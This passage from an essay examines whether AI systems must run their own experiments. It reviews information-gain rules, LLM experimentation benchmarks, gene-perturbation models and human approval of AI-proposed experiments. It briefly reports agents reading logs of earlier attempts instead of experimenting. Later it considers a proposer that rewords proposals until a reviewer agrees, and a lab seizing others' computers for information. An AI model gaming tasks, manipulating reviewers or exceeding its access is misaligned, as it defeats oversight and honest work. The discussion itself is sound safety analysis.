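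Being able to choose strings isn't always enough, either. An automaton might accept only one 20-digit binary code, like a combination lock. There are about a million codes, so nearly every test ends in rejection. Angluin's learner succeeds because it first guesses that the machine rejects everything and is given the correct code as a counterexample. Scientists studying nature have no one to give them counterexamples. A learner that relied on random checks instead would probably keep its first guess, which is wrong about only one code in a million.

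### Expected information gain

The usual rule for choosing experiments is to maximise expected information gain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for possibilities with probabilities p is −Σ p log₂ p. The expected information gain of an experiment e is the present entropy minus the average entropy once the result y is known:

EIG(e) = H(θ) − Σ P(y given e) × H(θ given y and e).

Here θ is the unknown quantity, such as the position of the threshold, and the sum runs over the possible results.

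Suppose the forecaster's first measurement is at 0.9. With probability 0.9 the alarm sounds, which leaves nine tenths of the range and gains log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits. With probability 0.1 it stays silent, which leaves one tenth and gains log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The expected gain is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits. A measurement at 0.5 gains 1 bit either way, so a forecaster following the rule chooses 0.5 over 0.9. Following the rule at every step gives the halving method.

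The rule ranks experiments by how informative they are likely to be, without favouring any particular result. Silence at 0.9 would be far more informative than the alarm, but the rule weights it by its probability and gives the forecaster no credit for arranging it. By contrast, an engineer looking for the hardest alloy scores each experiment by how hard the alloy turns out to be. In the earlier example of two theories that fit the data equally well, the rule would favour a test on which they disagree, whichever theory the result supports. The rule ignores side effects, however, so an experiment that wrecked the greenhouse could rank first unless somebody ruled it out.

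Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, give a formula for the case where results depend linearly on the unknown quantities and errors follow a bell curve. For a single unknown with variance v, and a measurement error with variance s, the gain is

EIG = ½ log₂(1 + v/s).

If the forecaster's uncertainty about the greenhouse temperature has a standard deviation of 3 °C and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 °C, a reading provides ½ log₂ 10 = 1.66 bits of information, whatever temperature it shows. In this case, an experimenter can work out the best series of measurements before taking any of them and gains nothing by adapting. Adapting helps only when one result changes which experiment is best next.

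The rule used to choose the next experiment can matter a great deal. Shah and Kartik compared two rules in a simulated system with eight uncertain mechanisms. A close relative of information gain, which picks the experiment expected to leave the least variance, found the best available experiment in 65 per cent of trials. A simpler rule, which picks the experiment on which the candidate models disagree most, found it in 2 per cent. With only two mechanisms, the rules tied in all 144 trials.

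All such rules assume that one of the candidate explanations is right. If all the candidates are wrong, an experimenter can become increasingly certain of the least bad one. Shah and Kartik therefore add a check on whether any candidate fits well enough. They tried it on 40 discoveries claimed by the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory that makes new materials. The check flagged all four claims that people later judged inconclusive and four of the 36 that held up.

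### AI systems that run their own experiments

The most useful tests of the value of choosing experiments give the same model some data that it chose and some that it didn't. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in 22 simulated worlds whose laws of motion differ from ours. In one, the force between particles periodically reverses, and in another some of the matter is invisible. The model places test particles, receives noisy records of their paths, and has up to 16 rounds to work out the law. To pass, it must predict new paths accurately and give an explanation of the law that is accepted by another model acting as judge.

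Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 per cent of the worlds on a single attempt and 50 per cent at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22 per cent and 36 per cent respectively. None of the six open models passed more than 9 per cent, even with five attempts.

Wiemann and colleagues then drew the particles' starting conditions at random, while the model still analysed the results and proposed laws. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did worse than when they chose their own experiments. The open models did about equally well either way. The comparison is fair to the models, but it favours adaptive design because random data is a weak baseline. In the threshold problem, random positions need about twice as many measurements as an even grid, which isn't adaptive either.

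*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, a fixed plan that spreads experiments evenly over the possible conditions. The task was to identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than the fixed plan. Better coverage can't explain this, because Gemini's experiments were less spread out and closer to the extremes of the range. Gemini also did better than Bayesian optimisation, an adaptive method normally used to find the conditions that give the best outcome. A program that used simulations and repeated fitting to calculate expected information gain did better than Gemini.

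Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, tested 11 models on 324 tasks built from altered physical laws, such as a familiar formula with a different exponent. The model sets the inputs to a simulated system and has to recover the formula. GPT-5 recovered 75.9 per cent of the formulas overall and 40.3 per cent in the hardest setting, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 65.4 and 16.7 per cent. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before answering, recovered 5.8 per cent overall.

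*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) used these altered laws to compare ways of collecting data. The paper's own system asks language models for several competing explanations, runs the experiment for which their predictions differ most, then refits all the explanations and repeats. The main language model was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. The table gives the percentage of formulas each method recovered on the altered laws and on 57 problems about how fast enzymes work.

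| Method | Chooses experiments | Altered physical laws | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula-search program | no | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| Bayesian experimental design | yes | 11.1 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | yes | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | yes | 67.6 | 35.1 |

Two of the methods that chose their own experiments recovered fewer physical laws than a program working from fixed data, so choosing experiments doesn't help by itself. LLM-AutoSciLab did better than that program, but it had better hypotheses as well as better data, so its lead doesn't show how much adaptive design contributed. Kabra and colleagues came closer to measuring this by removing parts of their system. Without the step that uses the competing explanations to choose experiments, performance fell substantially on every set of problems.

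LLM-AutoSciLab was also tested on networks of genes that switch one another on and off, where each experiment disturbs chosen genes. It recovered 14 of 45 networks exactly, compared with one for random experiments and three for the best method that used fixed data. Across all three sets of problems, the strongest competing methods that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match it, a much smaller difference than the hundredfold one in the threshold problem.

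Nägele and Marquardt (2025), in *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, gave GPT-5 Pro tools for running simulated experiments, writing code and plotting results, and asked it to discover the equations governing pendulums, waves and quantum spins. For all but two of the mechanical systems, it found the right equations in at least one of five attempts.

In a follow-up on two systems, the model instead received plots of the same number of experiments from random starting points, and it failed. But it also had no tools. When Nägele and Marquardt removed only the coding tool and still let the model choose experiments, it never found accurate numbers. The lack of tools could therefore explain the whole failure, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of choosing experiments.

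Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that contradict ordinary science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) reports the best of three runs for each model. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the world about cause and effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule about cause and effect but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three in ecology, physics or genetics. These scores show that models can learn unfamiliar rules by experimenting, but not how much they would have learned from data someone else had collected. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of repeating the experiments.

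*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) comes closest to laboratory work. Its six tasks are based on published experiments in biology, chemistry and materials science. Agents begin with a few measured designs, choose further batches to test, and then deliver a model that ranks untested designs. The best of ten configurations succeeded in 72 per cent of trials, but agents failed the hardest task in 25 of 30 attempts. Some agents found promising designs but couldn't predict which untested ones would do well, while others predicted well but had found too few good designs. Looking for good designs and learning to predict evidently require somewhat different experiments.

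### Bad experiments and wasted results

Two of Opus 4.7's attempts at the reversing-force world show how much the choice of follow-up experiments can matter. Both began with a general survey. In one, the model noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, ran much longer experiments, and found that the force changed with time. In the other, it guessed a simple law from the first moments of motion and then tested it on shorter and shorter timescales, where the reversal was too slow to see. Each result agreed with the guess, so the model became more confident and submitted the wrong law.

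Those experiments would have had low expected information gain if the model had considered a force that varies with time. Both laws predict the same motion on very short timescales, so the result can't favour either. The model's first mistake was therefore to leave the right kind of law off its list of possibilities.

Models also choose experiments that yield too little information to justify their cost. In a separate ARIA task, agents mixed 40 ingredients to make the best possible alloy, and paid for each experiment after the first 15. When they could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini's alloys were better on average, but in many runs it spent its time on elaborate search programs that exceeded the computer's limits.

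Sometimes the data are good enough but the model makes poor use of them. GPT-5.5's pass rate in DiscoverPhysics stopped improving after four rounds, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues think it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they let models run code. Weak models improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 50.6 to 40.9 per cent, apparently because it began refining formulas before it had considered enough of them. GPT-5 Pro sometimes missed oscillations plainly visible in its own plots.

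*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tries to measure how often failures are due to the data. It tests models on 80 generated systems, from ecologies to chemical reactions, whose workings are hidden. The model must decide which quantities exist as well as how they interact. It chooses experiments within a budget and submits a program, which is scored only on how well it predicts experiments the model never saw, including interventions the model could not have performed and runs much longer than usual. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models each solved between 17 and 24.

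For each failure, they took the true equations with the numbers left blank and fitted them to the data the model had collected. The fitted equations passed the test in 268 of 490 failures, so in those cases the model had enough data to fill in the numbers, though it may not have had enough to find the equations themselves. For example, ten readings might be enough to determine the slope of a line already known to be straight, but not to rule out every curve.

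The reverse test supports their view that structure is the main difficulty. They took the wrong programs that other models had submitted for systems GPT-6 Astra had solved, and refitted them to GPT-6 Astra's data. Only 11 of 197 then passed. But the weaker models couldn't revise their programs after seeing the better data, so the test doesn't show that the data would have been useless to them. These models might still have used it poorly, since with their own data they tended to keep whichever revision fitted past results most closely, even when it predicted new ones worse.

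Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the main source of error. Across 13 models, 94.5 per cent of the errors arose because the model hadn't collected the right evidence. The models pay for observations and experiments to find which variables directly affect an outcome. They need controlled experiments, which change one variable while holding the others fixed, because otherwise a variable that acts only through another one looks like a direct cause.

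Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the direct causes exactly in 14 of 15 cases when it was given controlled experiments, and in nine when it was given the same number of experiments with the other variables left free. It did badly when it had to design its own experiments, even when it was given the full causal diagram and asked only to measure the strength of each effect. In 15 attempts at that task, it ran no controlled experiments.

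The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because their tasks are hard in different ways. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the experiment right, since drawing the conclusion from a controlled experiment only takes comparing two averages. In *Unsatz*, the model has to invent equations that no single experiment reveals.

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a budget 125 times larger raised the models' success rate from 17 to 78 per cent, but they still experimented poorly, with only 15 per cent of attempts including a controlled experiment. Three models ran such experiments when given a written five-step procedure, and scored 87, 73 and 40 per cent. GPT-6 Astra ran them without being told to and scored 100 per cent.

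A much simpler method did almost as well. Liu and colleagues wrote a conventional statistical procedure that runs one controlled comparison for each variable and applies a standard test to the results. On the normal budget, it found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials. The procedure hardly adapts, since anybody could list the comparisons before seeing the first result.

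## Whether the predictor has to run the experiments itself

If someone can list the right comparisons in advance, anybody can run them and pass on the results. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when it received controlled experiments than when it had to design its own. This is some evidence against claim (b), which holds that the predictor itself must choose or run the interventions. But one benchmark doesn't settle the matter, because a poor experimenter can improve. The claim depends on whether a predictor can learn as much from a record of somebody else's intervention as from intervening itself.

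### What the record has to contain

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data are still experimental, not observational, for someone who only reads the paper reporting them.

The reader does have to know how each value came about. Suppose the gardener controls the greenhouse vent on half the days and a coin toss controls it on the other half. As before, the gardener opens the vent on 80 per cent of hot days and 20 per cent of cool ones. The table shows how often the bench passes 30 °C.

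| Days in the record | Vent open | Vent shut |
|---|---|---|
| Coin days only | 32.5% | 52.5% |
| Gardener's days only | 49% | 30% |
| All days, unlabelled | 41% | 41% |

The coin days show the vent's real effect, while the gardener's days again suggest the opposite. If nobody records whether the coin or the gardener controlled the vent each day, the two patterns cancel and the vent seems to do nothing.

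A useful record therefore includes what somebody set, the value they set it to, and how they chose that value. The person's identity matters only as a clue to what they were reacting to. If they chose by flipping a coin, the setting doesn't depend on the conditions at the time. If a gardener sets the vent according to the heat of the day, a forecaster can correct for the heat as long as the log includes it. But the gardener might also go by the feel of the air, which the log leaves out. Some of the vent's apparent effect may then be due to the weather, and a longer log won't correct the error.

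### When a model treats its own choice as evidence

When a model learns from experts and then acts, its own actions can lead it into a similar error. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes this error in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series from the items before it.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model can learn to predict these episodes without access to what the expert knew. Before the expert chooses, the model gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts the prize with probability 1, which is correct because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

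Now suppose the model itself picks a box at random and then applies the same rule to its own choice. Whichever box it picks, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, but half the time it finds the frog. Its log loss is then infinite, whereas a forecast of 0.5 would have given a loss of 1 bit.

The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden state, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the probability of θ is proportional to

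P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ and a).

The middle factor is how likely the expert was to act that way if θ were true. When the model acts without knowing θ, its action is no evidence about θ, so the calculation must leave that factor out. In the example, the probability of a prize then stays at 0.5 until the box is open.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that treats its own plays as the expert's multiplies a machine's odds of being the best, relative to any other machine, by 6 every time it plays it. A play that pays nothing cuts those odds to a third, so the odds still double after a losing play. In two of three runs of 20 plays, this model mostly played a machine that wasn't the best. A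 model that treated its plays as interventions settled on the best machine in all three of its runs.

To train a model to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act, ask the expert what the expert would have done in the same position, and score the model against that answer. The expert must be available during training because recordings alone are generally not enough. If the model's choice differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and another recording that starts with the model's choice may come from a case with a different hidden state. More recordings of the same kind don't help. The problem is small, however, when the observations reveal the hidden state.

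A predictor that never acts can make this error only if its own outputs get into its records. If people added its old forecasts to a new dataset as though informed observers had written them, retraining would reinforce its mistakes. LawZero's practice of recording the source of each claim should help prevent this. The error is therefore a reason to keep careful records, but it does not support claim (b).

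### Learning to experiment from an expert's records

A predictor can learn from recordings of an expert's experiments if nothing hidden drives the expert's choices. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with systems of five variables whose causal links changed from one episode to the next. Their expert was a program that set each variable in turn to see what changed. It then received a target variable and made the intervention that would raise it most. A neural network learned to imitate the expert's actions from recordings that included the experiments' results, without acting itself during training.

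In every training record, D had no influence on E, either directly or through other variables. Lampinen and colleagues then let the learner act on new systems in which D was the main influence on E. It ran its experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the optimal ones than to those of simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had given the highest value.

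The learner needed varied records. The main training set covered 1,277 causal structures. When trained on 428, the learner did less well on new systems, and with 195 it did poorly. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any episode, it learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations missing from the training records.

Lampinen and colleagues also gave a written puzzle to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The model had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. After four worked examples involving two of these features, it could solve puzzles involving the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

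So a model can learn how to experiment without running any experiments during training, but it still needs interventional data about each new system. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the learner's experiments with observation, the learner did much worse. This supports claim (a), that somebody must have intervened. To test claim (b), they would also have had to give the learner the results of somebody else's experiments on the new system. In the five-variable task, those results would probably have worked as well as the learner's own, because the experiments were a fixed sweep through all the variables.

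These systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues expect that models trained partly by acting will generally develop more robust strategies than models trained only on records.

### A robot model trained on recordings

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, combined passive video with recorded actions. They first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict a compressed description of what was missing. They then tested how well it anticipated what people would do, using kitchen videos that stopped one second before an action. Its five best guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged across types of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier model. But Assran and colleagues note that such predictions don't directly account for the effects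 of actions an agent might take.

To supply those effects, they used less than 62 hours of recordings in which people operated a robot arm by remote control. That is less than one hour of recorded action for every 16,000 hours of video. The recordings included both successes and failures, without labels to distinguish them. They also gave the arm's position in each frame, which showed how the operator had moved it. A second network learned to predict what the camera would show after a given movement.

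The team then tested the model on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. A planning program received a picture of the goal and used the model to predict the results of many possible movements. It carried out the first step of the best plan, took a new observation and repeated the process. The table compares the model's average success rates, in per cent, with those of Octo, a model that directly imitates recorded robot actions and had learned from over a million robot episodes.

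| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

The tests were small, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and the pick-and-place tasks needed pictures of the intermediate stages as well as the goal.

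The model never moved an arm during training, so recordings of people's interventions were enough to teach it roughly what its own movements would do. This counts against claim (b), but only for familiar physics, since cups and boxes behave much as they do in internet videos. The operators also reacted mostly to things visible on camera, so hidden causes were probably a minor problem.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

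Cell biology provides a test with less familiar mechanisms. Biologists can use the gene-editing technology CRISPR to turn a gene's activity up or down, then measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. Several groups have trained models to predict these changes for interventions that nobody has yet tried.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models with much simpler methods. In one dataset, biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half. Every model had substantially larger errors than a rule that adds the effects of the two single genes. For single genes absent from the training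 data, no deep-learning model consistently predicted the effects better than a linear model, or even better than the average of all the responses in training.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got their most useful result for claim (b) by changing the data their linear model learned from. Data from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly more than random numbers, but data from interventions in a different type of cell helped a lot, and the linear model that used it consistently beat all the others. The model improved by learning from interventions it had no part in choosing, which fits claim (a) and not claim (b).

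Later work has partly overturned the finding about simple methods. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* reports that several common scores poorly distinguish informative predictions from uninformative ones. With better scores, deep models beat the average response and linear models across 14 datasets. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 datasets and found that none consistently generalized to new cell types.

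The newest results are clearly better. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 recorded interventions. Across 32 test settings, it captured 49 per cent of the signal that any model could have captured. Predicting the average response captured 33 per cent, and the best earlier model of similar breadth captured 31 per cent.

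Predictions still tend to be poor for interventions unlike any on record. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied three versions of a widely used design. The average correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.34 to 0.44 overall, but fell to 0.07 to 0.14 for genes whose effects were far from anything in the training data.

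People can sometimes tell which of these models' predictions are likely to be wrong without running a new experiment. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each predicted response was from the nearest response in the training data, and this distance was a good guide to which predictions would be wrong. By contrast, the weather models trained without strong storms gave no sign that their hurricane forecasts were unreliable. When there is a warning, it helps people see where the next experiment would be useful, even though the model can't run it.

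Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes a competition in which entrants had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six types of cell. Their models had not been trained on data from disturbed cells of these types, and the organisers released no training set. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技, in *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), reported that the top seven teams all used real experiments to find their answers. This suggests that interventional data remained valuable, but it does not show that a model had to collect the data itself.

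### Dividing the work

These models already make predictions while people decide what to test. Wang and colleagues used CellGemma to look for ways to make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can recognise. The model predicted the effects of turning down each gene in the genome and of adding each of 15,000 compounds. The researchers then tested candidates absent from its training data. Some compounds increased the protein and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. In *SCALE* (2026), researchers similarly used predictions to choose which immune signalling molecules to test on blood cells.

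CellGemma ranked candidates by how well they would serve a medical goal. The same arrangement can instead rank experiments by expected information gain. Ordinary code lists possible experiments, gets the probability of each result under each rival explanation from the predictor, and uses those probabilities to compute the ranking. A person chooses an experiment, a laboratory runs it, and the result goes into the record along with what was set and why. Bengio likewise suggests in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people could use his system to plan experiments.

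Genes and compounds suit this arrangement because a program can list them all. Nobody can list every apparatus a physicist might build, so somebody still has to invent the candidates.

People's decisions can also distort the record. Suppose half of a laboratory's samples have spoiled, and an experiment works 80 per cent of the time with a good sample and never with a spoiled one. If a technician throws the spoiled samples away without noting it, the recorded success rate will be 80 per cent, but a robot that used every sample would succeed only 40 per cent of the time. This is the gardener's problem again, and the technician can prevent it by recording each discarded sample and the reason for discarding it.

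### What the delay costs

The most obvious cost is that each round waits for a person. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people take up a share h of the total time and everything else becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If human steps take half the time, speeding up everything else tenfold makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model can't make it more than twice as fast. If human steps take a tenth of the time, the limit is ten times as fast.

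Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where waiting for a person is a crippling disadvantage. In a laboratory, the experiment itself also takes time. If cells need 72 hours to respond to a treatment and a person then takes 8 hours to approve the next test, removing the person shortens each round from 80 hours to 72, or by 10 per cent. If the experiment is a simulation that runs in one minute, the same change shortens the round from 481 minutes to one. Requiring a person's approval therefore slows much of biology only slightly, but it greatly slows research done entirely on a computer.

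Changing the plan midway makes the delay worse, because a small change can take as long to approve as a large one. Suppose a project has 20 stages, each of which takes a day to run and a day to approve. It takes 40 days with approvals and 20 without. If each stage also needs two one-hour adjustments, the project takes about 22 days without approvals. If each adjustment also has to wait a day for approval, the project takes about 82 days, so approvals make it nearly four times as long rather than twice as long.

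Laboratories can recover some of this time by approving larger batches. In the threshold problem, 62 measurements in two rounds gave the same precision as ten measurements in ten rounds. Laboratories can also approve a rule instead of each step. A person could check the halving program once and let it run all ten rounds. This approach would also work for experiments that need a response within milliseconds. But a rule covers only the changes that somebody foresaw, so ordering stronger magnets for a half-built apparatus would probably still need a person.

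This delay does not reduce what a predictor can learn from a given set of results. An ideal predictor would reach the same posterior whoever approved the experiments, as long as the results were the same and properly labelled. Claim (b) is therefore weak if it is about what a predictor can learn, but much stronger if it is about how soon.

Speed may still determine which systems people use. Gwern expects competition to push people out of the process and their contribution to shrink as AI improves. His example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first people chose most of the moves, but later they mainly chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a wrong click. Experiments differ from chess because a person may review them to prevent harm, which can be worthwhile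 even if it makes the research slower and no more accurate.

### Whether a proposal that nobody refuses is an action

Some critics object that a system becomes an agent in effect if people always run the experiments it proposes, because those people then do little more than carry out its proposals.

Whether this is right depends partly on how the system chooses its proposals. Suppose a laboratory decides that from now on it will always run the second experiment on the list. A ranking by expected information gain would stay the same, because it depends only on the predictor's probabilities. A system trying to get a particular experiment done would move it to second place, because an agent's outputs depend on how people will respond to them.

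Designers could easily lose this property. If they trained the proposing program on how often people accepted its suggestions, it would learn to be persuasive. If they trained it on how useful its experiments were, they would bring back the feedback that Bengio and colleagues exclude from the Predictor's training.

Even with a neutral ranking, the laboratory as a whole still pursues information. That goal can be dangerous if the list of candidates is unrestricted, since taking over somebody else's computers might allow many informative experiments. People therefore have to control what goes on the list as well as what they approve.

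The objection also depends on who can refuse a proposed experiment. In his talk, Bengio counts a system as agentic to the extent that it reliably brings about outcomes despite chance and opposition. A program that proposes experiments but stops when a reviewer says no has little agency in this sense. It would have much more if it reworded the proposal until somebody agreed. A reviewer who has never refused anything may still be a check, but only if they understand the proposals and have time to read them. A laboratory could test this by adding a few proposals that any careful reviewer should refuse and counting how many the reviewer approves.

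## Why running experiments does not show control over outcomes

A system that chooses experiments, or gets people to run them, affects what happens in a laboratory, but this does not show that it can control the outcomes it predicts. People usually arrive at claim (c), that the predictor must be able to bring about those outcomes, by reasoning that experiments improve predictions and are also actions. They conclude that a system that predicts very well must be very good at acting, and can therefore control what it predicts.

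Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Controlling a variable requires actions that change it. An experimenter needs actions that provide information about the variable, and can have many of these without being able to change it.

### Flying into hurricanes

US government crews fly into and around hurricanes to collect data for forecasters. In 2025, NOAA, the civilian weather agency, flew 63 missions and the Air Force flew 77, according to Local 10's *New research reveals how hurricane hunters improve forecasts before and after landfall* (2026). The aircraft scan storms with radar and drop thousands of instruments into them each year. Each flight counts as an experiment because the crew chooses what to measure.

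Past studies found that the flights improve forecasts of both track and intensity by 10 to 20 per cent on average. This reduces the error in a track forecast four or five days ahead by about 25 miles. Newer research on ten hurricanes from 2017 to 2020 found that data collected while the storms were still over open water also improved forecasts of rainfall after landfall, by improving forecasts of the storms' paths inland.

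Nolan (2025), in *New Study Shows Hurricane Hunter Flights Significantly Increase Forecast Accuracy*, reports a larger figure for a single NOAA jet. Researchers at the University at Albany examined forecasts of Atlantic storms from 2018 to 2022. Forecasts made just after a flight by the jet were up to 24 per cent more accurate than those made without one, and forecasts of weaker storms improved most. NOAA decides which storms get a flight, and those storms may be easier or harder to forecast than the rest, so this wasn't a controlled test. Case studies of storms Marco and Zeta suggest that the flight data helped by correcting the forecasting model's starting position for the storm and its estimate of the winds that steer the storm.

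Those corrections happened inside a computer. The actual winds carried both storms ashore as they would have done anyway.

From 1962 to 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricane winds by dropping silver iodide into a few storms to freeze supercooled water, which is water that stays liquid below its freezing point. The researchers eventually concluded that hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for this to work, and that untreated storms go through the same changes they had credited to the treatment. The project taught meteorologists a good deal about how hurricanes develop, which helped them forecast later storms, but it didn't give them a way to weaken one.

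### Understanding and acting

The technology-policy writer Neil Chilson makes the same point about weather models in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, his January 2026 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Reason. He accepts that a model that can run experiments would predict better than one that can't, but argues that it still couldn't control the weather. Understanding and acting are distinct capacities, he argues; an economist, for example, can understand markets without directing them. Steering, he says, takes feedback, memory, actuators (the parts that act on the world) and persistent goals as well as prediction.

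This is a good answer to claim (c), but Chilson weakens it in two places. First, he says that systems without agency can't make certain predictions, which concedes claim (b), that the predictor itself must choose or run the interventions. Hurricane forecasting shows that this concession is unnecessary, because the crews fly and the forecasting model receives the data. Second, he says that engineers build the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan by traditional, interpretable methods. This is no longer true of leading agents, whose developers train the language model itself to plan and use tools. Understanding is still distinct from acting, but one network may now do both.

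Chilson adds that complex systems are hard to predict and therefore hard to steer. That is sometimes true, but control can succeed where prediction fails. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on a palm will be leaning in a minute, yet many people can keep it upright for that long by watching it and moving their hand. Prediction isn't sufficient for control, and the broom shows that detailed long-range prediction isn't always necessary either.

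### A quantity that anyone can predict and nobody can move

Control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with regulating machines, makes the gap exact. Consider a system with two hidden quantities, x₁ and x₂, which change at every step:

x₁ becomes 0.5·x₁ + b·u

x₂ becomes 0.9·x₂

Here u is an input that an operator chooses at each step, and b is a constant that determines how strongly the input acts. The only instrument measures the sum x₁ + x₂, without noise. The forecaster knows everything in the two equations except b.

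While the input stays at zero, two readings are enough to work out both hidden quantities. Suppose the readings are 18 and then 13. The second equals 0.5·x₁ + 0.9·x₂, so subtracting half of the first leaves 0.4·x₂ = 13 − 9 = 4. This means x₂ started at 10 and x₁ at 8, so the next reading will be 0.25 × 8 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. Engineers call this system observable because its readings, together with the known inputs, determine its hidden state.

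But if the input was always zero, even a very long record won't reveal b, because a system with b = 3 and a system with b = −50 would produce identical readings. One known pulse is enough to find b. If somebody sets u to 1 for a single step after the second reading, and the next reading is 13.1 instead of 10.1, then b is 3. The forecaster can then predict the reading exactly for any series of inputs. This is a simple example of claim (a), since somebody had to intervene, but anybody could have done so.

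A system is controllable when some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This one is not, because u doesn't appear in the equation for x₂. A forecaster can predict exactly that x₂ will fall from 10 to 3.49 over ten steps, but neither the forecaster nor the operator can change that.

The other quantity, x₁, is a fairer test of the argument because the experiment did help the operator control it. Once the operator knows that b is 3, they can move x₁ to any value with a single input. When x₁ is 4, for example, an input of 6 takes it to 0.5 × 4 + 3 × 6 = 20. But the pulse only revealed an effect that the input already had. If it had shown that b was zero, the forecaster's predictions would have become just as good, but the operator would have learned that the input was useless for controlling x₁.

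Controlling even x₁ takes more than prediction. The input has to be strong enough. If the input u can't exceed 1, the operator can't hold x₁ above 6, because 0.5 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 6. The operator also needs feedback. A constant input of 0.5 should hold x₁ at 3, but an unexpected leak that removes 1 at every step would lower it to 1. An operator who measures x₁ can notice the drop and raise the input to about 0.83, which brings x₁ back to 3. Finally, somebody has to choose the target, because the equations don't make 3 a better value than 20.

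Whether a system is controllable depends on which inputs are available, so a new input could make an uncontrollable system controllable. Nobody has found such an input for hurricanes, but the failure of silver iodide doesn't rule out that a more inventive experimenter might find one.

### What an experimenter does control

Defenders of the link between experiments and control can reply that every experimenter controls something, and that harder questions require control over more of the world. Whoever sends the pulse must be able to set u to 1 and know that it is 1. A physicist who wants to measure a rare particle decay has to hold magnets at a steady current, keep a chamber free of air, and persuade suppliers and funders to cooperate for years.

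This is true, and it matters for how dangerous an experimenting AI would be. But it concerns the causes the experimenter sets, not the outcomes that follow. The physicist controls the magnets to find out what the particles do.

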